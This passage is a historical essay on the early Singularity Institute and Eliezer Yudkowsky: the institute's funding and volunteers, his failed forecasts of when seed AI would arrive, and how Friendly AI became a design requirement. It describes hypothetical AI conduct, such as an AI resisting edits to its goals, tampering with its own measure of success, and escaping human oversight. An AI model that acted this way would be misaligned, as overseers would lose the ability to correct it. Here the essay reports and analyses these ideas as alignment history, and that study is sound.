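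This puts the institute somewhere between the plan's skeleton and short-term stages. It existed legally and had one full-time researcher, but not the two developers he had considered the minimum for a solid operation. The later stages required $10 million or more, at least a hundred times the institute's annual income.

Most of what is known about the Atkinses' share comes from the end of their support. The fellowship paid $24,000 a year plus free housing. Yudkowsky estimated that he would need about $32,000 a year to live equally well without the housing, so it was worth around $8,000 a year. If the Atkinses provided all of this at the same rate from September 2000 to October 2002, they gave about $52,000 in cash and $17,000 in housing, or roughly $70,000 in total. They may also have paid the legal fees and given to the general fund.

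This was a small sum by later standards. MIRI counts 4,488 donors since its founding, and the Atkinses are not among the ten it lists as having given at least $500,000. But in January 2000 Yudkowsky had written that he would soon have to cut his work on the Singularity to "very part-time" unless he found funding. The Atkinses' money let him continue full-time for two years, during which he wrote the *Levels* paper and *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length study of how to design a benevolent AI.

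They were not the only large donors, since Yudkowsky later mentioned "one of our previous major donors" without giving a name. Small gifts are harder to add up. In the plan, Yudkowsky had wanted to make small gifts easy, partly on the principle that "It's Their Planet Too", and had rejected paid memberships as one more obstacle to joining in. The Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a bulletin from just after this period, listed everyone who had given in March and April and expressed gratitude for gifts as small as $10.

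### Volunteers and gatherings

Yudkowsky expected volunteers to be most useful as writers, because articles and websites need no funding and people can write them in whatever time they have. Gordon Worley's guide for newcomers was an example of the writing he wanted. He estimated that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one person who would help, or perhaps a hundred if the audience was already interested in advanced technology. He also considered letting volunteers draft grant applications together, the way programmers write open-source software.

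The institute had no one in charge of volunteers for two years, until it appointed Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator on 6 September 2002. It relaunched its website on 1 October, with new introductory pages on what the Singularity was and why people should work towards it, and announced a mailing list for volunteers six days later. The Wikipedia article describes Rovner as full-time, but it also calls Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, the institute's second full-time employee. The first must have been Yudkowsky, so Rovner was probably unpaid.

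Its supporters met in person mainly at the Foresight Institute's gatherings in Palo Alto. At the spring 2001 gathering, a special interest group discussed the Singularity. In 2003 Yudkowsky gave a talk there called "Foundations of Order", which contrasted two processes that create order, evolution and intelligence. He described humans as a transitional case because evolution built them but they can use intelligence to build things. A seed AI, he said, would be an intelligence built by another intelligence. That year Michael Anissimov, a volunteer, spoke about accelerating progress and smarter-than-human intelligence at Transvision, a transhumanist conference at Yale. He joined the institute's staff in 2004.

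These gatherings gave the institute access to people who took nanotechnology seriously and were beginning to worry about AI. Yudkowsky had written that the institute should find at least one donor rich enough "that we simply don't have to worry", but it did not find one in this period.

### The Atkinses stop paying

On 7 November 2002, a month after the volunteers' list opened, the Atkinses' financial support ended. Brian Atkins explained in a message that he and Sabine could no longer give money because of a long series of personal financial problems, but that they still thought the institute well worth helping and would stay on the board. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*. The Wikipedia article calls 2002 the institute's best year yet and doesn't mention any of this.

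Yudkowsky assured readers he was in no immediate danger, because he had savings and the unnamed major donor had paid for four more months, starting in November. He could survive on $24,000 a year, though he would probably have to give up conferences. If no one came forward, he would live on his savings until they ran dangerously low, then look for a job that left him enough energy to do some work on the Singularity. He said he would consider this a failure, because the work could not realistically be done part-time. This situation was close to what he had described in the plan for an institute launched on $30,000.

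He had also lost faith in foundations. He now wrote that most of the big ones had interests too narrow for a project like his, took many months to decide, and left the decision to committees whose members were afraid of looking foolish to each other. He asked for leads on small foundations whose founders could decide for themselves, but thought an individual donor was the most likely source of funding.

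One of the institute's own rules made Yudkowsky's position worse. Because he was both a director and its research fellow, it paid him only from gifts that donors had set aside for the fellowship. The law didn't require this, but it was a sensible precaution against a director taking public donations for himself. According to *SIAI*, the tax returns state that no public funds went into his grants. The rule also meant that general donations did not fund the institute's only researcher. Atkins noted that the main fund was still accumulating donations, while Yudkowsky was preparing to live on his savings.

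Others took over, since the returns record further grants to Yudkowsky in 2003 and 2004. The episode still supports his case against shoestring operations, because the institute had come to depend on one married couple's finances.

In April 2003 Yudkowsky asked the SL4 list for programmers and an executive director. The director's job was roughly the one he had advertised in the plan. Emerson took it in March 2004, more than four years after Yudkowsky first tried to find someone else to do it.

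## Forecasts of when seed AI would arrive, and how they fared

By October 2000, the institute, which then had one paid researcher, had predicted on its website that its final AI would become more intelligent than humans sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It said this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. No such AI had appeared by 2020.

Yudkowsky gave many other dates between 1996 and 2002. Some were forecasts, and others were targets or guesses about what he could do if somebody paid for it. He drew this distinction himself sometime after the founding, when he wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a target date of 2005. He thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting it if someone gave him $100 million a year. Most of his plain forecasts were also wrong.

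### The dates

The oldest date comes from "Staring into the Singularity", which opens with the argument Yudkowsky had tried on Hanson, about AI researchers who keep doubling their own speed. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the passage, in which Yudkowsky extrapolated from then-current computing speeds and their doubling time that computers would match the brain's estimated processing power in 2021. He added that he'd like to do it sooner.

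AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* treats this as a 1996 prediction of a singularity in 2021, but both dates are uncertain. It cites Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, which a catalogue of links dates to May 2001. The calculation is probably older, since by January 2001 he was predicting a much earlier date, but nothing shows that it goes back to 1996. If 2021 is when computers match the brain, the essay's series of doublings takes another four years, putting the singularity in 2025.

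In March 1999, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the date for a superhuman seed AI and 2006 as the most optimistic date for Elisson. When another list member asked that September where 2020 came from, he answered that AI researchers would need that long "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005. In effect, he estimated that his own contribution would save up to fifteen years.

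Yudkowsky (1999) gave the most precise date in *>H: The next 100 months*, which he called his "hoped-for timeline". Little happens in it until July 2007. The institute then asks for the use of Planetary Computing Day, an invented custom in which everyone donates spare computing power to a charity on the eighth of each month. The seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. At nine in the morning it begins rewriting itself wholesale, and at ten it takes over the small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement. By eleven, tiny machines are copying themselves throughout the atmosphere, and the Singularity happens at two in the afternoon. The hundred months after he posted the timeline end in February 2008, so he may have picked the month to fit the title.

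The January 2000 plan set a target date of 2010, with 2005 preferable. Yudkowsky described this as the probable deadline for developing AI before nanotechnology, and warned that it was "not the most likely date". He thought it equally possible that both technologies would develop more slowly. His table of dates at the current rate still listed 2020 for AI.

| Source | Event | Range | Central guess | Kind | Outcome |
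|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Staring into the Singularity", 1996, revised to 2001 | Computers match the brain | None | 2021 | Forecast | About right for hardware, but no Singularity followed |
| Extropians post, March 1999 | A seed AI becomes superhuman | None | 2020 | Forecast | Wrong |
| Same post | Elisson becomes superhuman | None | 2006 | Best case | Nobody built Elisson |
| Yudkowsky, September 1999 | Other researchers create AI without him | None | 2020 | Forecast | Wrong |
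| Yudkowsky, October 1999 | The institute's seed AI starts running | None | 8 January 2008 | Hope | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky, January 2000 | The project finishes its seed AI | 2005 to 2010 | 2010 | Target | Missed |
| Institute's website, October 2000 | Its own AI passes human level | 2005 to 2020 | 2008 or 2010 | Guess, depending on funding | Wrong, though little money came |
| Yudkowsky, January 2001 | The Singularity | Up to 2020 | 2008 | Forecast | Wrong |
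| Yudkowsky, January 2002 | The Singularity | 2005 to 2020 | 2008 to 2015 | Forecast | Wrong |

It would be unfair to count the hope, the best case and the target as failed predictions. But a target is a poor one if nobody could reasonably have expected to reach it, and the plan itself gives grounds for doubting that this one was reachable. The institute had one researcher, and Yudkowsky wrote that even a couple of dozen people might not be enough to succeed by 2005 or 2010, although they probably could with unlimited time.

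The guess of October 2000 is harder to score because it depended on funding and the institute had not specified how much, so a lack of money could excuse almost any result. The institute took in less than $100,000 a year in 2002 and 2003, under a thousandth of the $100 million Yudkowsky had mentioned, and its supporters could argue that nobody ever tested the guess. But more money would have done little good while Yudkowsky lacked a design that engineers could program.

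In January 2001 and January 2002, Yudkowsky gave much the same dates on the Extropians list without mentioning funding, and those forecasts failed. He later said his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved both ends outward until an earlier or later Singularity seemed unlikely. By his own account, he had thought the world was unlikely to get past 2020 without one.

Later writers have sometimes quoted only the earliest year. On his blog, The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed a "Maes-Garreau Law", according to which most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He listed Yudkowsky as predicting the Singularity for 2005, the bottom of Yudkowsky's range. The law doesn't explain Yudkowsky's dates very well, because he was in his early twenties and could have expected to live to see a Singularity in 2040 as well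 as one in 2008.

### How 2025 became 2008

In January 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had moved his forecast for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, asked what had changed. He thought he remembered an even earlier forecast of 2035, when he would be 83, and admitted that 2025 had been "more comfortable". He wrote that the Singularity was now due before he would have paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky advised him not to rely on that, since the forecast range still went up to 2020.

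He made the change mainly because he was now confident that he could build the seed AI himself on a Beowulf cluster. He also said that he had lowered his estimate of the computing power it would need, that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he had expected, and that cognitive science and commercial AI had advanced somewhat faster.

The last reason he gave was that he had started asking a different question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to think he would ever receive a cent of Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. The answer to the pension question depends on when the Singularity will almost certainly have happened, while the answer to the newer one depends on the earliest date it plausibly might. Some of the seventeen years may therefore reflect no new information about AI.

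The cut in computing power, by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand, would have been enough to produce the new date by itself. A day later, Yudkowsky recalled his old estimate, which was that computers would reach human equivalence, at 10¹⁷ operations a second, in 2025. In the same discussion Brian Atkins assumed that chips double in speed every eighteen months. At that rate a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or 15 years, and a ten-thousandfold increase takes just over thirteen, or 20 years. If the AI needs that much less power, it can arrive that much sooner:

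2025 − 15 = 2010
2025 − 20 = 2005

The new date of 2008 falls between the two. So the forecast depended heavily on his untested argument about slow neurons.

Atkins expected chips of about 20 gigahertz by 2008 and home connections of at least 100 megabits a second, and concluded that computing power was "not going to be a problem". Ordinary desktop processors were still running at three or four gigahertz in 2008, because manufacturers had hit a limit on speed and begun adding more cores instead. This weakened an argument that relied on fast processors to make up for the brain's parallelism.

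Atkins was right about total computing power, though. The supercomputer Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, at least ten times Yudkowsky's reduced estimate, and the fastest machines passed the old figure of 10¹⁷ in 2018. The institute could not have afforded such a machine, and neither it nor those who could had a seed AI to run on one.

Fehlinger did not believe seed AI would arrive in 2008. He thought that year's technology would still be too crude to compare with biological machinery, even if someone connected every computer on the planet. He hoped for a new kind of hardware, such as molecular or quantum computing, which he expected to take longer. He was right about the date, but in focusing on hardware he too overlooked the larger problem, which was that nobody knew what program to write.

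Yudkowsky's optimism was not unusual among people who published dates. According to AI Impacts, Good predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive in 1993, give or take a decade. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss said in 2007 that it would take less than ten years and probably less than five. The forecasts that look best in late 2026 came from people who extrapolated trends for the whole field. Kurzweil, whose smooth curves had exasperated Yudkowsky, said 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, said 2028. Yudkowsky's forecast of 2020 for other researchers was too early, but by far less than the 2006 or 2008 he hoped for from his own project.

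Vinge's forecast range of 2005 to 2030 still has a few years left. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) reported that friends kept asking whether the world was on schedule, now that 2005 had passed. He stood by the range and still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

### "The next few years or decades"

Yudkowsky seems to have last given years for the Singularity in this period in January 2002. By April 2004 the institute no longer gave dates either. A blog post from that month, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), copied the institute's new description of its subject, in which the institute expected humanity to become capable of creating smarter-than-human intelligence "in the next few years or decades", perhaps by enhancing the brain, linking brains to computers, or through AI. The change may date from the relaunch of the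 website in October 2002.

In 2000 the institute had estimated when its own AI would succeed. The new wording estimated only when humanity would be able to do this by any of three routes. "Years or decades" was so vague that nobody could show it to be wrong for a very long time. It was a more honest account of what the founders knew, but much less useful to a donor who wanted to know whether the institute was making progress.

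The institute still planned to build the AI. In "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", online by 2005, Yudkowsky intended to do it with a very small team of brilliant people. He considered his new theory much deeper than the one in the *Levels* paper, but he set no deadline. Much later, he spoke of "an unknown deadline" in his interview with Scientific American.

By 2012, Armstrong and Sotala were systematically analysing predictions of when AI would arrive, using large databases that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had put together at the Singularity Institute.

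The missed dates don't refute the idea of seed AI. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. The "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one of these companies. Its contributors all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. This is recognisably the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described. But very large companies are running it on enormous amounts of hardware, and people still direct it, so he was wrong about who would start it and how, as well as when.

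### What the misses say about his later forecasts

In spring 2022, Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay in which he treated it as virtually certain that AI would kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that many people, especially newcomers, were accepting this on trust. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) used Yudkowsky's track record to argue that they should not.

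He gave two examples that he considered fairly clear failures: the prediction that nanotechnology would soon wipe out humanity, and the belief that Yudkowsky's small team had a substantial chance of building human-level AI before 2010. He also gave examples that he called disputable. In one, from a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that needed little computing power and abruptly transformed the world. Since then, progress in AI has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

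Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. He thought people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He put the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He acknowledged that he had picked examples that made Yudkowsky look bad, and that a full survey would be more favorable.

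In his example about the institute's AI, he quoted the range of 2005 to 2020 as a belief from 2001, but the institute had published it by October 2000. He also left out the warning that the range was a guess and depended on funding. This makes the failure look a little more clear-cut than it was, but the forecast still failed, because Yudkowsky also gave unconditional versions of it on the Extropians list.

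One defence of Yudkowsky is that he was very young when he made these predictions, and that quoting them is like digging up someone's bad high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to prevent it, and spend years working on the problem. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the current one. Garfinkel's impression was that Yudkowsky, in disavowing his early work, mainly explained why he had taken so long to see the danger of misaligned AI, which is a separate question from why he had expected his plan to succeed by 2008.

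Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to Garfinkel's whole approach. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most of Yudkowsky's peers have no comparable list of failures only because they never made big claims. He thought forecasters are mainly useful for showing others which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done this better than almost anyone. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for this and still give Yudkowsky's view of the world a lot of weight.

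Ngo worked out an example. Say that Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research, and everyone else thinks they are 10% likely. Cut his 90% in half for overconfidence, and give the result 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

That is about twice the 10% a person would reach by ignoring him, and Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a funding decision in such an uncertain field. Another commenter answered that the differences were often far larger. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity would matter in only one world in 10,000, so nearly all work against such pandemics would be pointless, whereas if the chance is below 50%, that work would keep more than half its value.

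Ngo's correction removes most of this disagreement. Halving 99.99% gives about 50%, which makes the pandemic work worth doing again. Both sides therefore reject Yudkowsky's near-certainty, the view Garfinkel most wanted readers to stop adopting. Garfinkel also moved toward Ngo's position, later granting that he had done little to weigh Yudkowsky's bad record against his long experience. He said he should have defended his main conclusion properly or dropped it, but he stood by the charge of overconfidence.

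The forecasts of seed AI support that charge, though less strongly than the number of failures in the table suggests. The dates given from October 2000 to January 2002 repeat one belief, so they count as one mistake. For a rough estimate of its size, suppose Yudkowsky's "unlikely" meant a 10% chance that the Singularity would not come by 2020. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that the chance of superintelligence in the first third of the century was at most 50%, which implies at least a 50% chance that it would not arrive by 2020. On that assumption, Bostrom's forecast gave the actual result at least five times the probability that Yudkowsky's did. That is a good reason to trust Yudkowsky less about dates and to discount his confidence generally. It is little evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill people, which depends on its goals.

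Yudkowsky has also done well with a forecast of rapid progress. In 2021 he and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and Longterm Wiki, which keeps a list of Yudkowsky's predictions, marks this one as correct. He had still thought it could easily fail to happen, so he was right only in being less sceptical than Christiano.

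## Friendly AI as a design requirement, 1999 to 2001

Yudkowsky's early forecasts were for a superintelligence of any kind, because he saw no need to design a good one. Until 2000 he thought that a mind far more intelligent than a person would do the right thing by itself. The argument goes like this:

1. There are real moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
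3. Having discovered them, it would act on them.
4. So any superintelligence would do what is right.

On this view, programmers who gave the AI values of their own would only get in the way.

### Why a superintelligence was supposed to be good

In *Ethics and Morality*, Yudkowsky (1997) told the Extropians that right and wrong are objective facts, like the laws of physics, and that people do not decide them. Physics uses complex numbers, which nobody can picture, and he expected moral truth to be just as foreign to the human mind. He wrote that, for all anyone knew, the Holocaust was a wonderful thing and liberty the greatest evil. He said he was working on greater intelligence because he wanted to find out.

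He also thought goals can be true or false, like beliefs. A year later Yudkowsky (1998) compared choosing the wrong goal to having a hallucination. The third premise depends on this comparison. Someone who learns she is hallucinating stops believing what she sees. If goals work like beliefs, a mind that corrects its mistakes will correct its goals too.

He had an answer for people who doubted that moral truths exist. In December 1998 he set it out for a list member who had asked why he wanted a Singularity. Let *p* be the probability that at least one goal has real value. If no goal has any, then every action is worth zero. The expected value of an action A is therefore

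*p* × V(A) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × V(A),

where V(A) is what the action is worth if some goal does have value. Since *p* multiplies the value of every action alike, it never changes which one is best, and a person can act as if *p* were 1. Nobody knows which goals are the valuable ones, but a superintelligence could work it out, so the thing to do is build one.

The cancellation works only for the first premise. If moral truths exist and a superintelligence knows them but does something else, the outcome could be terrible, so its value isn't zero and doesn't cancel.

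Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, pointed out this gap within days. He noted that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. A superintelligence should be able to recognise good and bad, he argued, but it would not necessarily be moved to act on that knowledge. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, tied to a moral system that valued human survival.

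Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He warned that a design mistake, such as too rigid a definition of "human", might lead an AI to keep people alive and screaming for trillions of years, forbidding them to change themselves even to relieve their boredom. He put the chance that forcing values on an AI would bring paradise instead of extermination at 1%, then lowered it to one in 10,000 because people who enhanced their own intelligence would need the same constraints. He also thought that ensuring superintelligences were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

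Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by their moral terms, so a clumsy definition need not be fatal. Designers could also add safeguards, such as a rule letting humans overrule the others by democratic vote. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed climbing into the driver's seat before it picked up speed. He would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive", and added that it would be good insurance in case human life turned out to have great moral value.

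Bostrom was right about the gap. Designers could make disastrous mistakes, as Yudkowsky said, but leaving the values out doesn't avoid them. An AI that makes plans must have a goal, and if the programmers don't choose it carefully, the goal will be whatever their code happens to produce.

Yudkowsky wrote that if the third premise were false and superintelligences weren't bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out short of trying it. He was replying to Bostrom, who had argued that if waiting a year would greatly improve everyone's chances of survival, it would be right to wait. Yudkowsky answered that delay would probably make things much worse, because humanity might wipe itself out first.

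The argument allowed for human extinction. In a passage that another list member quoted that week, Yudkowsky accepted that exterminating humanity might be ethically correct, and said he would leave the decision to a superintelligence even if he knew everyone would die as a result. He could therefore believe that superintelligences would do right and still, a few months later, call it a coin flip whether they would treat humans well. When Billy Brown argued in the same March 1999 discussion that a superintelligence would hardly care about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms, Bostrom asked why it wouldn't, if it stood to gain.

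The idea still has defenders. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* disputes the now common view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. It argues that an AI able to reason about everything would also reason about morality and realise that pleasure is worth pursuing, as people did even though they evolved to reproduce. But people are a poor test, because they also evolved sympathy and a desire for one another's approval, and nobody has seen how general reasoning affects the goals of a mind that starts with neither.

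### Brian Atkins and the fallback

Years later, Yudkowsky (2008) described this error in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, writing that he had given a mysterious answer to the question of what morality is. When people objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he had dismissed this as denial, because he had used his own intelligence to work out his code of ethics and because nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. These reasons show that ethics requires some intelligence, but not that enough intelligence guarantees it.

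Yudkowsky dated his first doubt to 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he wrote that he had liked the old argument partly because it left no grounds for conflict. If anything was right, building a superintelligence was, so nobody could have a justified reason to oppose it. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them, even if life was meaningless.

Yudkowsky could reply that if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But those people would still have a motive to oppose his project and support another that respected their wishes, so the conflict he thought he had removed was back. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky felt that people who help you out of altruism should really be doing what they think they are doing. He also ruled out keeping quiet,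 because somebody might invent a reliable lie detector before the Singularity.

So he began to ask how to write a "fallback" morality into an AI, for use if superintelligences turned out not to get their motives from pure logic. In the calculation above, this replaces the zero with something that depends on what people want. Compare an AI that has a fallback with one that doesn't. Let *p* now be the probability that the original argument is sound, in which case the AI without a fallback is worth 1 and the other is worth 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the extra work. If the argument is unsound, the AI without a fallback is worth 0 and the other is worth 1. The fallback is the better choice when

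*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) > *p*, or *c* < (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Someone who is 90% sure of the argument should therefore still want the fallback, unless adding it would reduce the AI's value by more than a ninth. This reasoning let Yudkowsky take up the problem without admitting that he had been wrong, and by his own account he did so, treating friendliness as a contingency plan. Having the plan then made it easier for him to concede a 10% chance that he had been mistaken, and later a 20% chance.

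The idea was less new to Yudkowsky than his account suggests. In 1998 Bostrom said that people want to survive whether or not morality requires it, and proposed building a concern for human survival into AI as insurance. Yudkowsky called that immoral. By 2000 he had a friend and donor whose life was at stake in the project, and this seems to have moved him more than Bostrom's argument had.

Yudkowsky wrote this account eight years later, and it is also a parable about perfectionism, but a message from the time supports its main point. On 6 November 2000, he told the Extropians that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because objective morality was his default assumption. He said he had since got over this and could now phrase everything about friendliness in terms of cause and effect. In 2008 he was harder on himself, saying that even in 2001 he had not admitted any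 important mistake. The two statements are compatible if he had stopped relying on objective morality but still thought it likely.

### "Friendly AI" and the answer "Yes"

Paul Hughes, another Extropian, wrote about a "friendly singularity" in December 1998. Yudkowsky was using "friendly AI", in lowercase, by 5 September 2000, in a discussion that began with congratulations on the new institute. Michael Lorrey expected an AI to understand that it owed its existence to its makers, and to help people in exchange for more computing power and autonomy. He expected its overseers to put it down if it turned out to be a psychopath.

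Yudkowsky asked where the AI's desire for independence was supposed to come from. He thought oversight would fail unless the overseers were more intelligent than the AI. He also thought nobody could put down a superintelligence "like some kind of wounded pet", so people would have to make that decision before the AI became superintelligent. He objected to the word "control" because a slavemaster controls someone who already has desires of his own, whereas the designer of an AI decides which desires it will have. He added that people do not perform "research" in this area and that "one gets it right the first time."

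In October the institute answered "Yes" on its website to the question of whether its AI would be friendly. By then Yudkowsky regarded friendliness as something a competent designer could and should include. The answer was a bold statement of intent, since he had not finished explaining how to design a friendly AI.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

He had started that explanation in September as a short supplement to "Coding a Transhuman AI", but it took him eight months. The draft he released for comment on 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was 740 kilobytes, more than twice the size of the rest of the guide. The work also delayed the Flare language. When Adrian Tymes mentioned that he had offered to help with Flare and was still waiting for the notes, Yudkowsky answered that he had been too busy with "Friendly AI".

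Version 1.0 followed on 15 June. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The requirement applies however intelligent the AI becomes. Designers therefore may not rely on the AI being too stupid to cause trouble or believing something false, because such methods may work for years and then fail completely. They should also assume they cannot restrain the AI by force.

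Yudkowsky thought most people mistakenly imagined an AI as a person. Humans are prone to selfishness, resentment and the urge to hit back because these traits helped their ancestors reproduce. An AI has no such ancestors, so it would retaliate only if it concluded that retaliation served a goal it already had, and it wouldn't rebel merely because it was taking orders. This is a good argument against the robot uprisings of films. But kindness and conscience evolved too, so it is an equally good argument against expecting an AI to be good without being designed that way, which Yudkowsky had expected until recently.

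In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used an example rather than a list of rules to explain what designers should build into an AI. He described a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and direct cars accordingly, though nobody had told it the answer. The AI should also be able to recover from its makers' mistakes. A perfect one would do the Friendly thing even if one programmer had misunderstood what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them had. If somebody later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, it would redesign itself to match.

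Yudkowsky proposed several mechanisms to bring this about. In the most important, which he called "external reference semantics", the AI treats its present goals as its best guess about something outside itself, and treats what the programmers tell it as evidence. An AI whose goal is whatever its goal file contains has a reason to stop anyone from editing the file, but one that thinks the file may be inaccurate has a reason to welcome the correction. The AI would also study where its goals came from, so that it could distinguish a programmer's considered view from a typing error. In July 2001 he summed up the idea by saying that a Friendly AI should absorb the thinking people use to improve and correct their goals, and not just one person's goals at one moment.

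The goals also had to survive self-modification. A seed AI can rewrite any part of itself, including any safeguard that it would rather not have, so the safeguards last only if it wants to keep them. An AI judges a proposed change by its current goals. If it wants people to be well, and it expects a change to make it stop wanting that, it has a reason to reject the change. This reasoning protects against changes whose effects the AI foresees. It does nothing about mistakes, and Yudkowsky discussed several kinds:

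- **Wireheading.** The AI tampers with its own measure of success, as one of Eurisko's heuristics did when it claimed credit for other heuristics' discoveries.
- **Subgoal stomp.** Something the AI wanted only as a means displaces the end it was supposed to serve.

Yudkowsky's suggested precautions included "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI tests simulated versions of itself under handicaps, and a "flight recorder" that stores enough information to reconstruct the AI's history. In a "controlled ascent", the AI would hold back its own improvement until its friendliness had caught up.

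Yudkowsky anticipated a kind of objection that later became standard, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and the AI kills everyone by turning the Solar System into computers to work on it. He replied that the story is frightening only because everyone who hears it knows that the AI's action is unfriendly. If programmers could build an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements, they might not have to compromise.

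Bostrom's 1998 objection also applies to this reply, since an AI could understand exactly why people would be horrified and carry on. Yudkowsky now accepted that designers had to make an AI care as well as understand, and the mechanisms were his attempt to do so. But they don't explain how to get an AI to treat its programmers' words as evidence about what it ought to want in the first place. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made a related criticism in 2003. One defence of the institute's guidelines was that they were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard replied in *SIAI critique*, a page collecting his exchanges with the institute, that values can be derived only from other values.

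Yudkowsky soon replaced the theory's account of what Friendliness is, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The requirement about self-modification lasted longer. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which MIRI wrote when it was still the Singularity Institute, uses "Friendly AI" to mean AI with benevolent motives that remain stable as it improves itself.

### The guidelines and the outsiders

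The institute wanted other AI projects to take precautions too. According to Timelines Wiki, it published the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" on 14 June 2001, the day before version 1.0 of the book that gave their background came out. The guidelines recommended features that might soon become necessary for "forward compatibility", so that an AI built for an ordinary purpose could later become Friendly without its makers starting again. The book also had a chapter, subtitled "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass", for projects that did not expect to cause a Singularity.

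The obvious project to persuade was Webmind, where Ben Goertzel was chief technology officer. In October 2000, Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel expected an AI to become more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that the rise would be very fast, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" in case it was. The second request was more reasonable, because the effort wasted on unnecessary precautions would be small compared with the catastrophe that missing ones could allow. Goertzel later called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and Drexler also praised it. Both tributes appear at the front of the book, so they are not a representative sample of opinion.

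The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick predicted that mainstream AI researchers would find the idea premature, like fitting a horse and buggy with a windshield that could survive the sound barrier. Yudkowsky answered, "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy..." He was right that self-improvement is the relevant difference, but nobody in 2000 had a self-improving AI, and researchers who didn't expect to build one had little reason to follow his guidelines.

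The draft reached a wider public when Declan McCullagh covered it for *Wired* in April 2001. His article was called "Making HAL Your Pal", after the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yudkowsky thought comparisons like this misled people, though he made them himself. The institute's short introduction *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which Kurzweil's website published two weeks after the *Wired* article, defines the term by contrast with the evil AIs of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*.

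### Why Yudkowsky still wanted speed

Yudkowsky had just decided that AI could be dangerous, but he didn't slow down. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign, and marks "selective support" (help for the safer projects) with a plus.

One argument in *Creating Friendly AI* was new. As Alex_Altair summarises it in a wiki article of the same name, making an AI friendly takes understanding, which faster computers don't supply. Faster computers do make it easier to build an AI of any kind, because programmers who understand less can make up for it with brute force. Each year of hardware progress therefore favours unfriendly AI, so the people who care about friendliness should finish early. The older arguments about nanotechnology also supported finishing early, since an AI with a conscience could help with other dangers.

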